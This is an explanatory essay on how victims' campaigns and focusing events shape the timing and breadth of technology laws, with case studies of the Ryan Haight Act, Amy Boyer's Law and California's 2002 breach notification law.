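# How victim advocacy has set the timing and shape of technology harm legislation

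## How a harm becomes a law, and how to measure a law's breadth

In victim-led advocacy, people who suffered a harm, or their families, campaign for a law, often with support from lawyers and campaign groups. Such campaigns have helped bring about many technology rules, including those on intimate images shared without consent and on children's use of social media. Some of the resulting laws are named laws, which are named after a person who suffered the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. Researchers also call these apostrophe or eponymous laws. A well-known example is Megan's Law, the American statute on notifying neighbours about sex offenders.

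Legislators are writing rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. They proposed most of those rules before anyone could point to a victim of the risks in question. The history of earlier laws is relevant to the current argument because it can show whether laws usually wait for victims, how long they take once victims appear, and whether they end up narrow or broad.

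### Naming, blaming and claiming

Most injuries are never taken up as a cause. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) split the path from injury to dispute into steps to show where people drop out. In naming, people tell themselves that an experience has injured them. In blaming, they hold a person or organisation at fault and believe that something could be done. In claiming, they take the grievance to that party and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins if the party refuses or stalls.

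The running example is asbestos. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only when they stopped taking it for granted. A sick worker could then blame the employer or the manufacturer, and then seek compensation. Most of the injuries that never lead to a claim drop out early, because people do not perceive the injury, blame themselves, or complain to friends but never to the company.

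Technology can make naming even harder. People may not notice for years that a thief has copied their personal data, and they may never learn that their photograph is circulating in a private group.

Felstiner and his co-authors were writing about disputes, but the same sequence applies to legislation, except that the claim goes to a legislature and the remedy is a rule for everybody. They also describe how a private claim can become public. A woman in Chicago whom police had strip-searched during a routine traffic stop won damages, then described the case on television, and hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. A court can also narrow a claim. People hurt by a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but Felstiner and his co-authors note that courts award only money for unintentional injuries. That gives some victims a reason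 to try a legislature.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Claims that reach a legislature compete for its attention. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why a few get through, and Signé (2026) summarises his theory in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Three streams run through politics more or less independently: problems that people think government should solve, worked-out proposals, and political conditions such as elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The streams usually have to be joined by policy entrepreneurs, whom DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as people who put considerable time, energy and resources into tying their preferred solution to a problem.

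The theory depends heavily on the proposal being "ready", because attention moves on quickly and a proposal drafted after the window opens will often arrive too late. American laws named after victims fit this well. Fanarraga (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, studied 47 such federal laws and found that 26 had already failed in Congress as bills with the same or very similar text but no victim's name. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008, which restricts online pharmacies, is named after an 18-year-old who died in 2001 after buying Vicodin over the internet. A member of the House had introduced the first bill on the subject in August 1999, while Haight was still alive.

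Policy windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or near miss that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Kingdon coined the term but defined it loosely, and Thomas Birkland later gave it a stricter definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives both definitions. In Birkland's, the event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have any effect.

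Many shocking events do not change the law. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings repeatedly draw attention and seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the issue is so divisive that rival advocates flood the debate with competing accounts of the problem. Their review also finds that opportunities to pass legislation tend to come from accumulated experience rather than a single event. According to Signé, an event's effect also depends on existing public interest in the subject, clarity about causes and harms, and organised groups ready to mobilise.

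Much of the harm that people attribute to technology doesn't fit Birkland's definition well. It builds up slowly across many households and shows up first in statistics. DeLeo and colleagues found that even COVID-19 fell short of the definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. A single death, by contrast, has a date, a name and often a family able to speak about it, so it can give a slow, scattered harm some of the suddenness and concentration that the harm otherwise lacks.

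### Who pays and who benefits

Kingdon's theory is about timing. It has less to say about why some proposals meet far stiffer resistance than others, and for that the usual starting point is James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who edited *The Politics of Regulation* in 1980. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and its benefits are spread across the population or concentrated on identifiable groups. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, gives the four resulting types:

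| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread widely** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **Costs concentrated** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

Rules that make a few technology companies pay to protect the public belong in the lower left cell. In theory they should hardly ever pass, because each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while each member of the public gains too little to write a letter. The political scientist R. Shep Melnick derives the same expectation from Mancur Olson's theory of why people join groups, using clean air as the example. Cleaner air would help each person in a large, disorganised population slightly, while the cost would fall on relatively few firms.

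Yet such rules do pass, which Wilson attributed to skilled entrepreneurs who can rouse dormant public feeling, usually by exposing a scandal or exploiting a crisis, and put opponents on the defensive. Melnick notes elsewhere that in the United States these entrepreneurs were often members of Congress allied with public interest groups.

In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who have recent evidence for a similar mechanism. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin's investigators went through about two million emails from Goldman Sachs and found staff disparaging a product that the bank was selling to its clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. Culpepper says they still disliked it, but stopped blocking it within days of Levin's hearing because they did not want to defend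 Goldman on television. The effect did not fully last. In 2018 the first Trump administration loosened the rules for a group of smaller banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which ran into a crisis in 2023. In survey experiments that Culpepper and Lee ran in six countries, reading about a corporate scandal raised support for regulation, though emphasizing the victims added little.

Victims do not fit neatly into Wilson's table. The benefit of a safety rule is spread thinly over everyone it might protect, but a parent whose child has died cares about it intensely and may campaign for years without material gain. Such a family can do the entrepreneur's work, and the death can serve as the scandal. The scheme also has a gap, which DeLong credits the legal scholar Peter Schuck with identifying. Often nobody knows how the costs and benefits of a rule will be distributed, and this is true of rules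 for most new technologies.

### Four groups behind one bill

At least four groups take part in making a victim-led law, and their aims can differ. News coverage tends to credit the law to "the victims."

Surviving victims may want something immediate and personal, such as the removal of an image, and may not want to be named publicly. Bereaved families cannot get back what they lost, so they tend to ask for prevention and for recognition of the person who died. Professional advocates, such as lawyers and campaign staff, bring knowledge and stamina, but also aims that predate the case. Felstiner and colleagues observed that lawyers often shape a dispute to suit their own interests. Organisations such as the Sierra Club may adopt one person's lawsuit as part of a larger campaign. Sponsoring legislators need a bill that can pass, and may already have one drafted.

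Fanarraga concludes from the recycled bills and two other findings that most named laws are a device for passing what lawmakers already wanted. Of the 63 people whose names appear in the 47 federal laws, 45 had campaigned for legislation or had relatives who did, which leaves 18 whose names were used without a campaign by them or their families. The laws' most common purpose was to change criminal punishments, and every law that did so made them harsher.

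The recycled bills are good evidence that the proposals came first, but weaker evidence of exploitation, since a family may sincerely want a bill that already exists. Fanarraga also points out that named laws peaked in election years, but Congress passes more laws of every kind in the second year of its two-year term, which is always an election year.

### Five questions about breadth

A narrow rule covers only one kind of harm, victim, actor or act, while a broad rule sets a general standard for many harms or actors, usually before harm occurs. Laws are often narrow in one respect and broad in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions.

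- **Whom does the law protect?** The answer may be a small class, such as children under 13, or everybody.
- **Which harms count?** A law may list one harm or leave the list open.
- **Whom does it bind?** Some laws reach only the individual wrongdoer, others a single industry, others any organisation that handles a certain kind of data.
- **Does it demand a specific act or a general standard?** "Delete the file within two days" is a specific act. "Take reasonable care" is a general standard, and somebody has to decide later what it requires.
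- **Does it apply before or after harm?** A duty to assess risks applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. A penalty, or a duty to notify people of a theft, takes effect only once something has gone wrong.

The answers do not add up to a score, and a broad law is not necessarily a strong one. A narrow ban with heavy damages can affect a company more than a broad duty that no regulator enforces.

### Two intervals

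Timing needs two measurements. The first is the interval from harm to first bill, which starts with the event, or with the first public report if the harm has no single date, and ends when a legislator introduces the first bill aimed at it. The second is the interval from that introduction to enactment, including any time spent on failed versions. This split has some theoretical support. Signé describes a revision of Kingdon's model in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a separate "decision window", where vetoes and party numbers matter more, determines whether it passes.

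Fanarraga's figures roughly match these two intervals. The first bill to mention the victim's name came an average of 4.86 years after the event, or 3.73 years without Emmett Till, who was murdered in 1955 and whose law dates from 2008. The interval varies enormously, and Megan Kanka's name was in a bill 13 days after her murder. The laws took an average of 286 days from introduction to enactment, compared with 213 for all laws Congress passed over roughly the same period, so a victim's name does not seem to have made bills move faster.

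The 286 days underestimate the second interval as defined here, because Fanarraga counted from the version that passed. The law on online pharmacies took nine years if we count from the 1999 bill, and its first interval is negative if Haight's death is the harm. The sample also leaves out every named bill that never became law.

### A worked example: the Video Privacy Protection Act

In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork, President Reagan's nominee for the Supreme Court, the *Washington City Paper*, a free weekly, published a list of films that Bork's household had rented from a local video shop. The films were innocuous, but the ease of getting the list alarmed Congress. A bill appeared in the House in October 1987, about a month after the list was published, and Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act about a year later, in November 1988.

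| Question | The Act's answer | Narrow or broad |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Anyone who rents, buys or subscribes to video from a provider | Fairly broad |
| Which harms count? | Disclosure of which videos an identifiable person obtained | Narrow |
| Whom does it bind? | Businesses that rent, sell or deliver video | Narrow |
| Specific act or general standard? | No knowing disclosure without consent or another listed exception; destruction of old records | Specific |
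| Before or after harm? | Mostly after, through lawsuits for damages; the destruction rule applies earlier | Mixed |

The Act closely matches the incident that prompted it. It applies to video shops but not to bookshops, although a list of someone's books reveals at least as much, and it does not apply to the newspaper. The drafters worded one part more broadly, covering cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", and plaintiffs have since used that phrase to sue streaming services.

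The Video Privacy Protection Act was hardly a victim-led law, since legislators such as Senator Patrick Leahy pushed for it, rather than Bork. It may have passed quickly partly because members of Congress rented videos too. One of the frameworks in Signé's survey calls this kind of direct effect on decision-makers "proximity".

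## What a victim's story does to a bill's support and timing

Congress did not put Bork's name on the Video Privacy Protection Act. When sponsors do name a bill after a victim, they presumably expect the name to help. Researchers have studied whether it does by asking ordinary people about a bill they had read and by examining the dates on which Congress introduced and passed named laws.

### The same bill with and without a story

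*The Power of Victim Narrative* (2026), by the psychologist Krystia Reed and three colleagues, reports three experiments in which more than 670 people read a proposed law and voted on it. Some participants saw only the legal text, while others also saw a victim's name and story. *The Psychological Power of Naming Legislation After Victims* (Petrova, 2026) describes what the groups read and how they voted.

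In the first experiment, 112 university students read the text of a real bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. Half also read about Rosemary, a teenager who died by suicide after six weeks in solitary. Everyone who read about Rosemary voted for the bill, compared with about three quarters of those who read the legal text alone. In the second experiment, 194 adults from an online panel considered a bill to require drug and alcohol monitors for people on parole. Nearly 80 percent of those who read about a teenager's death in a crash with an intoxicated driver supported it, compared with about 60 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for participants' views on bodily autonomy and on whether current laws were too harsh.

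Both of those experiments presented the name and the story together. In the third, each of 365 undergraduates saw the name, the story, both or neither. The story raised support substantially. The name alone made only small differences, none statistically significant on the main measures. A title like "Rosemary's Law" would therefore do little for a voter who had never heard of Rosemary. Outside the laboratory, the two are harder to separate. By the time Congress passed Megan's Law in 1996, many voters had already heard the story from the news, and the name alone may have been enough to remind them of it.

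It is less clear why the story works. *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), the press release from Reed's university, UTEP, gives sympathy as the main explanation, but the experiments only partly support that. In the second experiment, sympathy statistically accounted for the link between reading the story and backing the bill. In the third, the story again raised both sympathy and support, but Reed and colleagues found that sympathy did not explain the support.

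A victim's story may win support partly by helping people understand the bill. Petrova reports that some students in the first experiment voted against the limits on solitary confinement because they thought the bill promoted it. Nobody who had read about Rosemary made that mistake. Some of the 25-point gap therefore came from better understanding, which is hard to call manipulation. A better comparison would have given the other students a plain explanation of what the bill did.

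### One victim or many

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a specific person more readily than a large group of unseen people. Researchers usually cite the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1968, for the idea. The effect may not be large. In a 2016 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, Lee and Feeley found a small average effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated a well-known charity experiment and found no effect.

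These results do not contradict Reed's, because the comparisons differ. The charity experiments typically compare one victim's story with statistics about many victims, while Reed's control groups read about no victims at all. A story can easily be more persuasive than bare legal text without being more persuasive than a good account of how many people a problem has hurt, and no one in Reed's experiments read such an account. For a campaigner deciding whether to lead with one death or with the statistics, the weak replications are probably the more relevant evidence.

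Socia's *Driving Public Support* (2022) comes closer to the right comparison. In August 2020, 1,000 American adults read about a proposed law with tough new penalties for using a hand-held phone while driving. One of the nine versions presented the law as a response to recent high-profile accidents. The other eight named it after a pedestrian killed by a driver who was checking email. The victim was a child or an adult, male or female, and Black or White, with a name chosen to suggest race and gender (Latisha, Trisha, DeShawn or Shawn Davis).

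Overall, the named versions raised the odds of strong support by a factor of 1.61. About half of all respondents strongly supported the law, which implies roughly 39 percent for the unnamed version and 51 percent for the named ones. When the eight named laws were compared with the unnamed one individually, only the ones named for Latisha as a child, Latisha as an adult and DeShawn as a child did significantly better. Support for the adult Latisha's law was 23 percentage points higher than for the adult Trisha's. The victim's age made no significant difference.

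Socia had expected the opposite, since criminologists have long argued that the public's "ideal victim" is a young White woman or girl. The survey took place during the Black Lives Matter protests, while campaigners were pushing for a "Breonna's Law" in memory of Breonna Taylor, and Socia thinks this probably influenced the answers. The result is also less certain because each version had only about 110 readers. Socia chose to compare "strongly support" with every other answer after seeing that the versions differed most there, which can make an effect look bigger than it is. The experiment also varied the name and the story together, so it cannot show which mattered.

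### From voters to legislators

None of these experiments tested legislators. Participants read a short text once, with no opposing argument and no other bills to consider. A member of Congress hears from lobbyists, votes on the record and has thousands of bills to choose from, most of which die because nobody schedules a vote. Reed's bills were also fairly popular without a story, and extra popularity may do little for a bill stuck in committee.

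Naming a bill after a victim might help it in a way these experiments could not detect. Socia describes how the name puts supporters on the victim's side and makes opponents look indifferent to the victim, or soft on crime. That could help the bill even if no voter changed their mind, as long as legislators feared that voters would. Culpepper gives a similar account of the Republicans' retreat over Goldman Sachs.

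Critics of named laws often call them "crime control theater", meaning laws that calm public alarm about a crime without doing much to reduce it. According to Petrova, scholars who use the idea think such laws depend on a simple story with an obvious villain and a sympathetic victim. Reed's team based its experiments on this idea and found evidence for only half of it. The sympathetic victim raised support, but the story about the crash did not make participants see people on parole as less human. Rosemary's story, meanwhile, won votes for a bill that would make the state treat young offenders more gently.

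The experiments also cannot show whether a law is theater, because that depends on what it does once in force. Some of the clearest examples of empty gestures in Fanarraga's sample of 47 federal named laws are not crime laws. The Joshua Omvig Veterans Suicide Prevention Act of 2007 ordered a comprehensive prevention programme but authorised no money for it. The Caroline Pryce Walker Conquer Childhood Cancer Act of 2008 passed by unanimous consent, then received no funding in 2008 or 2009. But Fanarraga concludes that pure symbolism explains only some of the 47 laws, and that sponsors used most of them to pass something they already wanted.

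### The Ryan Haight Act

That conclusion rests largely on the 26 laws, 55 percent of the sample, that had already failed as bills without a victim's name. In three cases the first bill was introduced before the harm occurred. Since named laws also took longer than average to pass, Fanarraga infers that a name makes a bill more likely to pass but does not make it pass faster. One of the three, the law on online pharmacies, is a good test of this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2007* (2008) records much of the sequence of events.

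| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1999 | Representative Klink introduces the first bill |
| 2001 | Ryan Haight dies |
| 2004–2006 | Senators introduce three more bills, none with Haight's name |
| March 2007 | Senators Feinstein and Sessions introduce another, and the Senate later renames it after Haight |
| 2008 | The Senate passes its version |
| June 2008 | A House version appears, with Haight's name |
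| September 2008 | Both chambers pass the House version |
| October 2008 | The bill becomes law |

The unnamed bills failed and a named one passed, which seems to fit the inference well, but other things had also changed by 2008. The committee cites a count of websites advertising or selling controlled prescription drugs that rose from 342 in 2006 to 581 in 2007. The Drug Enforcement Administration told the senators that 34 known or suspected rogue pharmacies had dispensed more than 98 million doses of hydrocodone products in 2006. President Bush devoted part of a radio address to prescription drug abuse in March 2008.

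The pharmacy industry also supported the bill. HCPLive reported that the chain drugstores' trade association worked closely with the sponsors to make sure the bill clearly separated rogue sites from licensed pharmacies. That removed an obvious source of opposition. The Congressional Record's *Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008* (2008) shows that by September the bill was so uncontroversial that the House took it up under suspension of the rules, a shortcut for measures with wide support.

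The text had also changed, though accounts differ on how much. Fanarraga describes the earlier bills as identical or highly similar to the final law. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the 2007 bill grew out of earlier ones but that senators had "modified substantially" what they took from them. If the committee is right, the unnamed bills were earlier drafts, and the redrafting explains some of the law's success.

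Haight was not the only victim the sponsors could have named the bill after. The committee listed eight other people who had bought drugs online, seven of whom died and one of whom suffered brain damage. One of the eight was Jason Surks, who was 19. With so many cases, the sponsors could have named the bill after someone years earlier.

### Does a name improve a bill's chances?

Even a perfect match between the old and new texts would not show whether a victim's name helped the bill pass. Suppose a bill has the same modest chance of passing in every Congress, with or without a name. It will probably fail a few times first. If its sponsors add a name once a suitable case comes along, the name will appear on the later attempts, including the one that succeeds. Fanarraga would then find a bill that failed without a name and passed with one, even though the name had no effect.

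The unborn victims law of 2004 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a victim's story from that of political conditions. Republicans had introduced six versions of the bill since 1999. In May 2003, soon after prosecutors charged Scott Peterson with murdering his pregnant wife Laci and their unborn son Conner, Republicans introduced a nearly identical bill with the victims' names, and it became law 11 months later. The speed after so many failures suggests that the case helped, but Republicans had also taken control of the Senate in January 2003. In Kingdon's terms, political conditions and public attention to the problem changed within a few months of each other, so the dates don't show how much each contributed.

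A proper test would need two groups that are missing from the sample, named bills that failed and laws without names. Socia mentions one bill from the first group, Oklahoma's Bobbi White Act, which honours a teacher who died in a distracted-driving accident. Legislators had been proposing it since 2017, and by 2021 it still had not passed the state senate. If most laws without names also had failed predecessors, as seems likely in a legislature where most bills fail, then 55 percent would not be remarkable.

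Naming a bill after a victim probably helps it slightly, since a story that moves voters probably also moves some of the legislators who depend on their votes. Fanarraga found that the Eric Williams Correctional Officer Protection Act passed at its first attempt, after two unnamed bills on pepper spray in prisons had failed. The act also went further than the earlier bills. The first had proposed only a pilot programme, while the act required the Bureau of Prisons to issue the spray to staff in its higher-security facilities. But the size of the effect is unknown, and the 26 failed bills do not measure it.

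### Why the speed figures are weak

The inference about speed rests on the gap between 286 days for named laws and 213 days for all laws. Fanarraga timed only the version of each bill that passed, and bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so no law in the sample could take much longer than two years. The times ranged from 24 to 697 days and mostly show how far into a Congress each bill passed.

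How long the Haight Act took to become law depends on which bill the count starts from. It took 113 days from the House bill of June 2008, much faster than the average law, but 572 days from the Senate bill of March 2007 and over nine years from the first bill on the subject. A supporter of named laws could use the first figure to argue that names speed up passage, and a sceptic could use the last to argue the reverse.

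The 47 laws also include fewer than 47 independent cases, because Congress passed some of them together in packages. Eight entries in Fanarraga's list share both their introduction and enactment dates with at least one other entry. For example, the AMBER Alert law, the Code Adam Act and Suzanne's Law were all introduced on 13 January 2003 and became law on 30 April. Counting each package once leaves 42 separate cases.

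The wait before a victim's name is first attached to a bill is even harder to summarise. It averages 4.86 years with a standard deviation of 8.82 years, and the standard deviation exceeds the average even without Emmett Till's case. Because a wait can't be negative, this usually means that many waits are short and a few are very long, so the average is a poor guide to how long the wait will be after any particular death.

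### Amy Boyer's Law

Lawmakers responded quickly to Amy Boyer's killing, but her family had more important concerns than speed. On 15 October 1999, Liam Youens, who had been obsessed with Boyer since high school, shot her dead outside her workplace in New Hampshire. She was 20. According to *The Amy Boyer Case*, a summary by EPIC, a privacy group that supported her family in court, Youens had bought her Social Security number from an internet search firm called Docusearch for $45. Docusearch charged another $109 for her work address, which a subcontractor had obtained by phoning Boyer and pretending to be from her insurance company.

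Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire consulted Amy Boyer's family and introduced a bill to stop the commercial display of Social Security numbers without consent. *Amy Boyer's Law*, in the Congressional Record, shows that the bill carried her name from the start. Fanarraga dates the version that passed to July 2000, nine months after the murder, and it became law that December as part of a large spending bill. It probably moved quickly because Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and anything attached to one passes with it.

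By then the bill had changed a great deal. The Register's *Net 'Privacy' Bill Rewards Data Marketers* (2000) reported that a trade group for data brokers had lobbied for exceptions. The new wording let data merchants, financial institutions and private detectives keep exchanging Social Security numbers among themselves, and let local governments sell records that contained them. Boyer's stepfather, Tim Remsburg, told the *Washington Post*, "It sure isn't as effective as what I asked for at the beginning."

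Remsburg and his wife Helen objected more strongly in a letter that McCullagh (2000) published in *Amy Boyer's Father Responds to Privacilla Report*. They had understood that only law enforcement, credit bureaus and financial institutions would have access to the numbers, but they read the new version as letting brokers keep selling them to people like their daughter's killer. In the same exchange, Marc Rotenberg of EPIC wrote that privacy groups also opposed the bill. Congress was about to pass a bill named after Amy Boyer over the objections of her family and their natural allies.

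Congress then cancelled the restrictions in Amy Boyer's Law, which were not due to apply for another two years. The notes to the US Code's *Sec. 408* (2001) show that the spending act containing them took effect on 21 December 2000, and that a second act of the same date repealed them as if they had never been enacted. Fanarraga counts the law among the 47 enacted, which is technically correct, but it never protected anyone. In 2001 Gregg and Senator Dianne Feinstein tried again with the U.S. Senate's *Social Security Number Misuse Prevention Act of 2001* (2001), whose title did not mention Boyer.

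The family had more success in court. Boyer's mother sued Docusearch, and in February 2003, according to EPIC, the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that information brokers and private investigators can be liable for harm that results from selling personal information. The bill dealt with Social Security numbers, but the ruling was broader in at least one respect, because it could also cover the sale of a work address. Youens used Boyer's work address to find her.

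Haight's name went onto a bill that legislators had been refining for years and that the main industry had accepted. Boyer's went onto a new bill, which the industry reshaped as it moved through the legislature. Businesses influenced the final wording of both laws despite the victims' names. Wilson's scheme would predict this, because data brokers had a strong interest in the details of the exceptions, while most voters would never read them. A victim's story can make it awkward to oppose a bill openly, but it gives much less protection against changes to a definition or an exception.

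### Whose names

The people federal laws are named after are not representative of those who come to harm. Of the 63 in Fanarraga's sample, 47 were White, 11 were Black, two were Hispanic, one was Asian, one was Native American, and one, who appears under a pseudonym, was of unknown race. All eight named laws from the 1990s honoured White victims, and the first named after a Black victim dates from 2004.

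Eleven of the 63 people, or about 17 percent, were Black, which is more than the Black share of the American population. But seven of the eleven belonged to one family, the Dawsons of Baltimore, who died in 2002 when their house was set on fire in retaliation for reporting drug dealing. Only five of the 47 laws carry a Black person's name, and two of those also name White victims. That is far below the Black share of American murder victims, which is around half, though not every named law concerns a murder.

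Other counts found a similar pattern. Kulig and Cullen, whose 2017 study Fanarraga drew on, listed 51 state and federal laws from 1990 to 2016 and found that 86.3 percent honoured White victims. Leibman's *Memorial Laws* (2009) examined all 43 such laws that state legislatures passed between 1994 and 2005 and found that the typical victim was White, female and under 18.

The federal laws fit that description less well. Of the victims, 33 were male and 30 female, and their median age was 20. The average age rose from under 19 in the 1990s to about 25 in the 2010s, partly because five of the 13 laws from the 2010s honoured police officers, a firefighter and others who were harmed at work. But Congress does seem especially responsive to the youngest victims. Three of the four people with more than one federal law in their name were under ten (Adam Walsh, Megan Kanka and Amber Hagerman), and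 all four were White.

Socia's respondents did not prefer White victims or children, which suggests that the causes of this pattern may lie in earlier stages, where journalists decide which deaths to cover, legislators decide whom to meet, and families decide whether they can afford to campaign. But this was one survey in an unusual summer, so it can't rule out public preference as a cause. All four people with more than one law named after them had relatives who campaigned. Adam Walsh's father, John, established the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 1984 and created the television programme *America's Most Wanted* in 1988. The Adam Walsh Act became law in 2006, on the 25th anniversary of the boy's abduction. Few bereaved parents have a television programme or could keep up a campaign for that long.

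## Data breach notification: a law that tells people they are victims

Amy Boyer's parents knew that a broker had sold their daughter's details, but most people whose personal data is stolen don't know it, so they can't ask a company for compensation or a legislature for a law. Breach notification laws are meant to fix this by requiring that people be told when their personal data has been taken. California passed the first such state law in 2002, and all fifty states had one by 2018, though very few of the people these laws protect ever campaigned for them.

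### The Teale breach

On 5 April 2002 an intruder broke into a server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which stored payroll records for California's state government. The records included the names and Social Security numbers of about 265,000 state employees. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) reports that staff discovered the intrusion during routine maintenance on 7 May and that employees heard about it on 21 May. The server was outside the centre's firewall and lacked a software patch that would have stopped the attack. A police task force had told the centre not to report the breach while it investigated.

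The 265,000 people exposed included all 120 members of the state legislature. Joseph Simitian, one of them, recalled in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009) that each legislator received the same form letter as everyone else. Littler, an employment law firm, also reported that legislators were among those exposed.

The idea for a notification law came before the breach. In February 2002 Simitian, a first-term Assembly member from Silicon Valley, was preparing a modest bill to make websites post a privacy policy and follow it. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, Simitian asked two privacy lawyers if they would add anything to it. Deirdre Mulligan, from a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested requiring notice of security breaches but called it a long shot. Chris Kelly, who had been chief privacy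 officer at the internet company Excite@Home, expected industry to fight the idea and thought it would at least make a good bargaining chip.

Simitian's bill got through the Assembly with 41 votes out of 80, the bare minimum. After the Teale breach, Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, wanted a bill on the subject too. The two agreed to replace the contents of bills they already had with identical text on breaches. Peace used SB 1386, by which the law is usually known, and Simitian used AB 700, an abandoned bill on digital signatures. Plural's *SB 1386* (2002), a record of the bill's progress, shows a committee vote of 16 to 7 in mid-August, followed by final votes of 78 to 0 and 39 to 0. The governor signed it on 25 September, and the duty took effect on 1 July 2003.

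Simitian thought it helped enormously that every legislator had just been a victim. Signé's survey calls this effect proximity, and it was stronger here than with Bork's video rentals because the legislators' own data had been taken. It also helped that the bill regulated state agencies, so Republicans could support it as a rebuke to the bureaucracy, and that amendments had removed most of industry's objections by the end of August. As with the Ryan Haight Act, the first bill came before the harm usually credited with the law. About seven months passed between Simitian's first bill and the governor's signature.

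### What a company has to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) applies to state agencies and to any person or business that does business in California and holds computerised personal data. An organisation that has had a break-in has to work through these questions:

1. Is the data covered? The data must combine a person's name with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number plus any code needed to use it. Legislators added medical information later.
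2. Was there a breach? The law defines one as unauthorised acquisition of data that compromises its security, confidentiality or integrity. It doesn't count if an employee obtains the data in good faith for work.
3. Was the data encrypted? If both the name and the number were encrypted, the organisation need not tell anyone.
4. Who must be told? Notice goes to every California resident whose data an unauthorised person acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired. A contractor that holds data for another business must tell that business.
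5. How soon? Notice must go out "without unreasonable delay", but the organisation may first work out the scope of the breach and repair its system. Police can postpone notice if it would impede a criminal investigation.
6. In what form? The usual form is a letter or an electronic message. If notice would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the organisation can rely on email, its website and the major statewide media.

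The law lets customers sue for damages caused by a company's failure to notify them of a breach, but not for damages caused by the weak security that allowed it.

On the five questions about breadth, the law is broad in whom it protects and whom it binds, since it applies to nearly every industry and to the state itself. It covers a narrow set of harms, mostly kinds of financial identity theft. It requires a specific act, notification, and only after a breach.

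The law would probably have made little difference at Teale. Nobody noticed the intrusion for the first month, and the law does not require anyone to look for intrusions. For the next two weeks the police wanted the breach kept quiet, and the law allows a delay for that reason.

Several of the limits address complaints from business. In June 2002 the Investment Company Institute (2002), the trade association for mutual funds, wrote to Peace to oppose the bill. It estimated that one member with 15 million shareholders would have to spend about $5 million on postage after a single breach. The draft then also required notice if data "may have been" accessed, which the institute thought would alarm people needlessly. The final version required notice only if data was acquired or reasonably believed to have been acquired, and it let a company with 15 million customers give notice by email and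 through the media instead of by mail. Simitian also lists the exemption for encrypted data among the concessions to industry.

The institute had two other objections that the amendments did not resolve. One was that the duty starts when a company discovers a breach, so a company that never checks its systems has nothing to report. The other was that the bill would affect people and businesses outside California, which it later did.

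### ChoicePoint and the demand for more laws

ChoicePoint, a Georgia data broker, held files on nearly every American adult. Con artists posing as legitimate businesses opened accounts with the company and bought people's records. ChoicePoint learned of the fraud in October 2004, when the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department began investigating a case of identity theft. In February 2005 the company notified about 35,000 people, all in California.

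According to AP's *Calls for federal regulation grow with data retailer scandal*, a ChoicePoint spokesman at first said the company had no evidence that the problem extended beyond California. In the Los Angeles Times' *Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, its marketing director later explained instead that the company had told every Californian whose data might have been accessed, but had waited for investigators to establish that there were victims nationwide before writing to anyone else.

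Officials in other states wanted their residents to get the same letter. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* describes a coalition of 19 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, who pressed ChoicePoint to notify everyone. AP counted 38 making that demand by the end of the week. ChoicePoint agreed to send another 110,000 letters, although no law outside California required it to. The company used the California law as its guide, according to Claims Journal (2007). The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, later put the number affected at more than 163,000. At least 800 of them suffered identity theft, according to a later FTC statement.

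ChoicePoint's handling of an earlier case suggests that it would not have notified victims without the law. ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* describes a 2002 incident that the company apparently did not disclose to the people involved or the public. The FTC also alleged that subpoenas had alerted the company to fraud going back to 2001. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy office, told Pew that without the notification law the company "wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody."

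The law also affected who was counted as a victim. Bingisser (2008) points out in *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* that the first estimate covered only people whose data was taken after the California law took effect in July 2003. People whose data con artists had taken earlier got no letter.

*Data Breach Notification Laws* (Joerling, 2010) lists four more companies that soon reported breaches, all within about a month: Bank of America, the payroll firm PayMaxx, the shoe retailer DSW and the data company LexisNexis. Bank of America had lost a backup tape with 1.2 million records. Each announcement gave campaigners in other states a reason to ask for a law like California's. In Alaska, the consumer group AkPIRG (2005) argued for a state bill by telling legislators that the ChoicePoint total included about 250 Alaskans.

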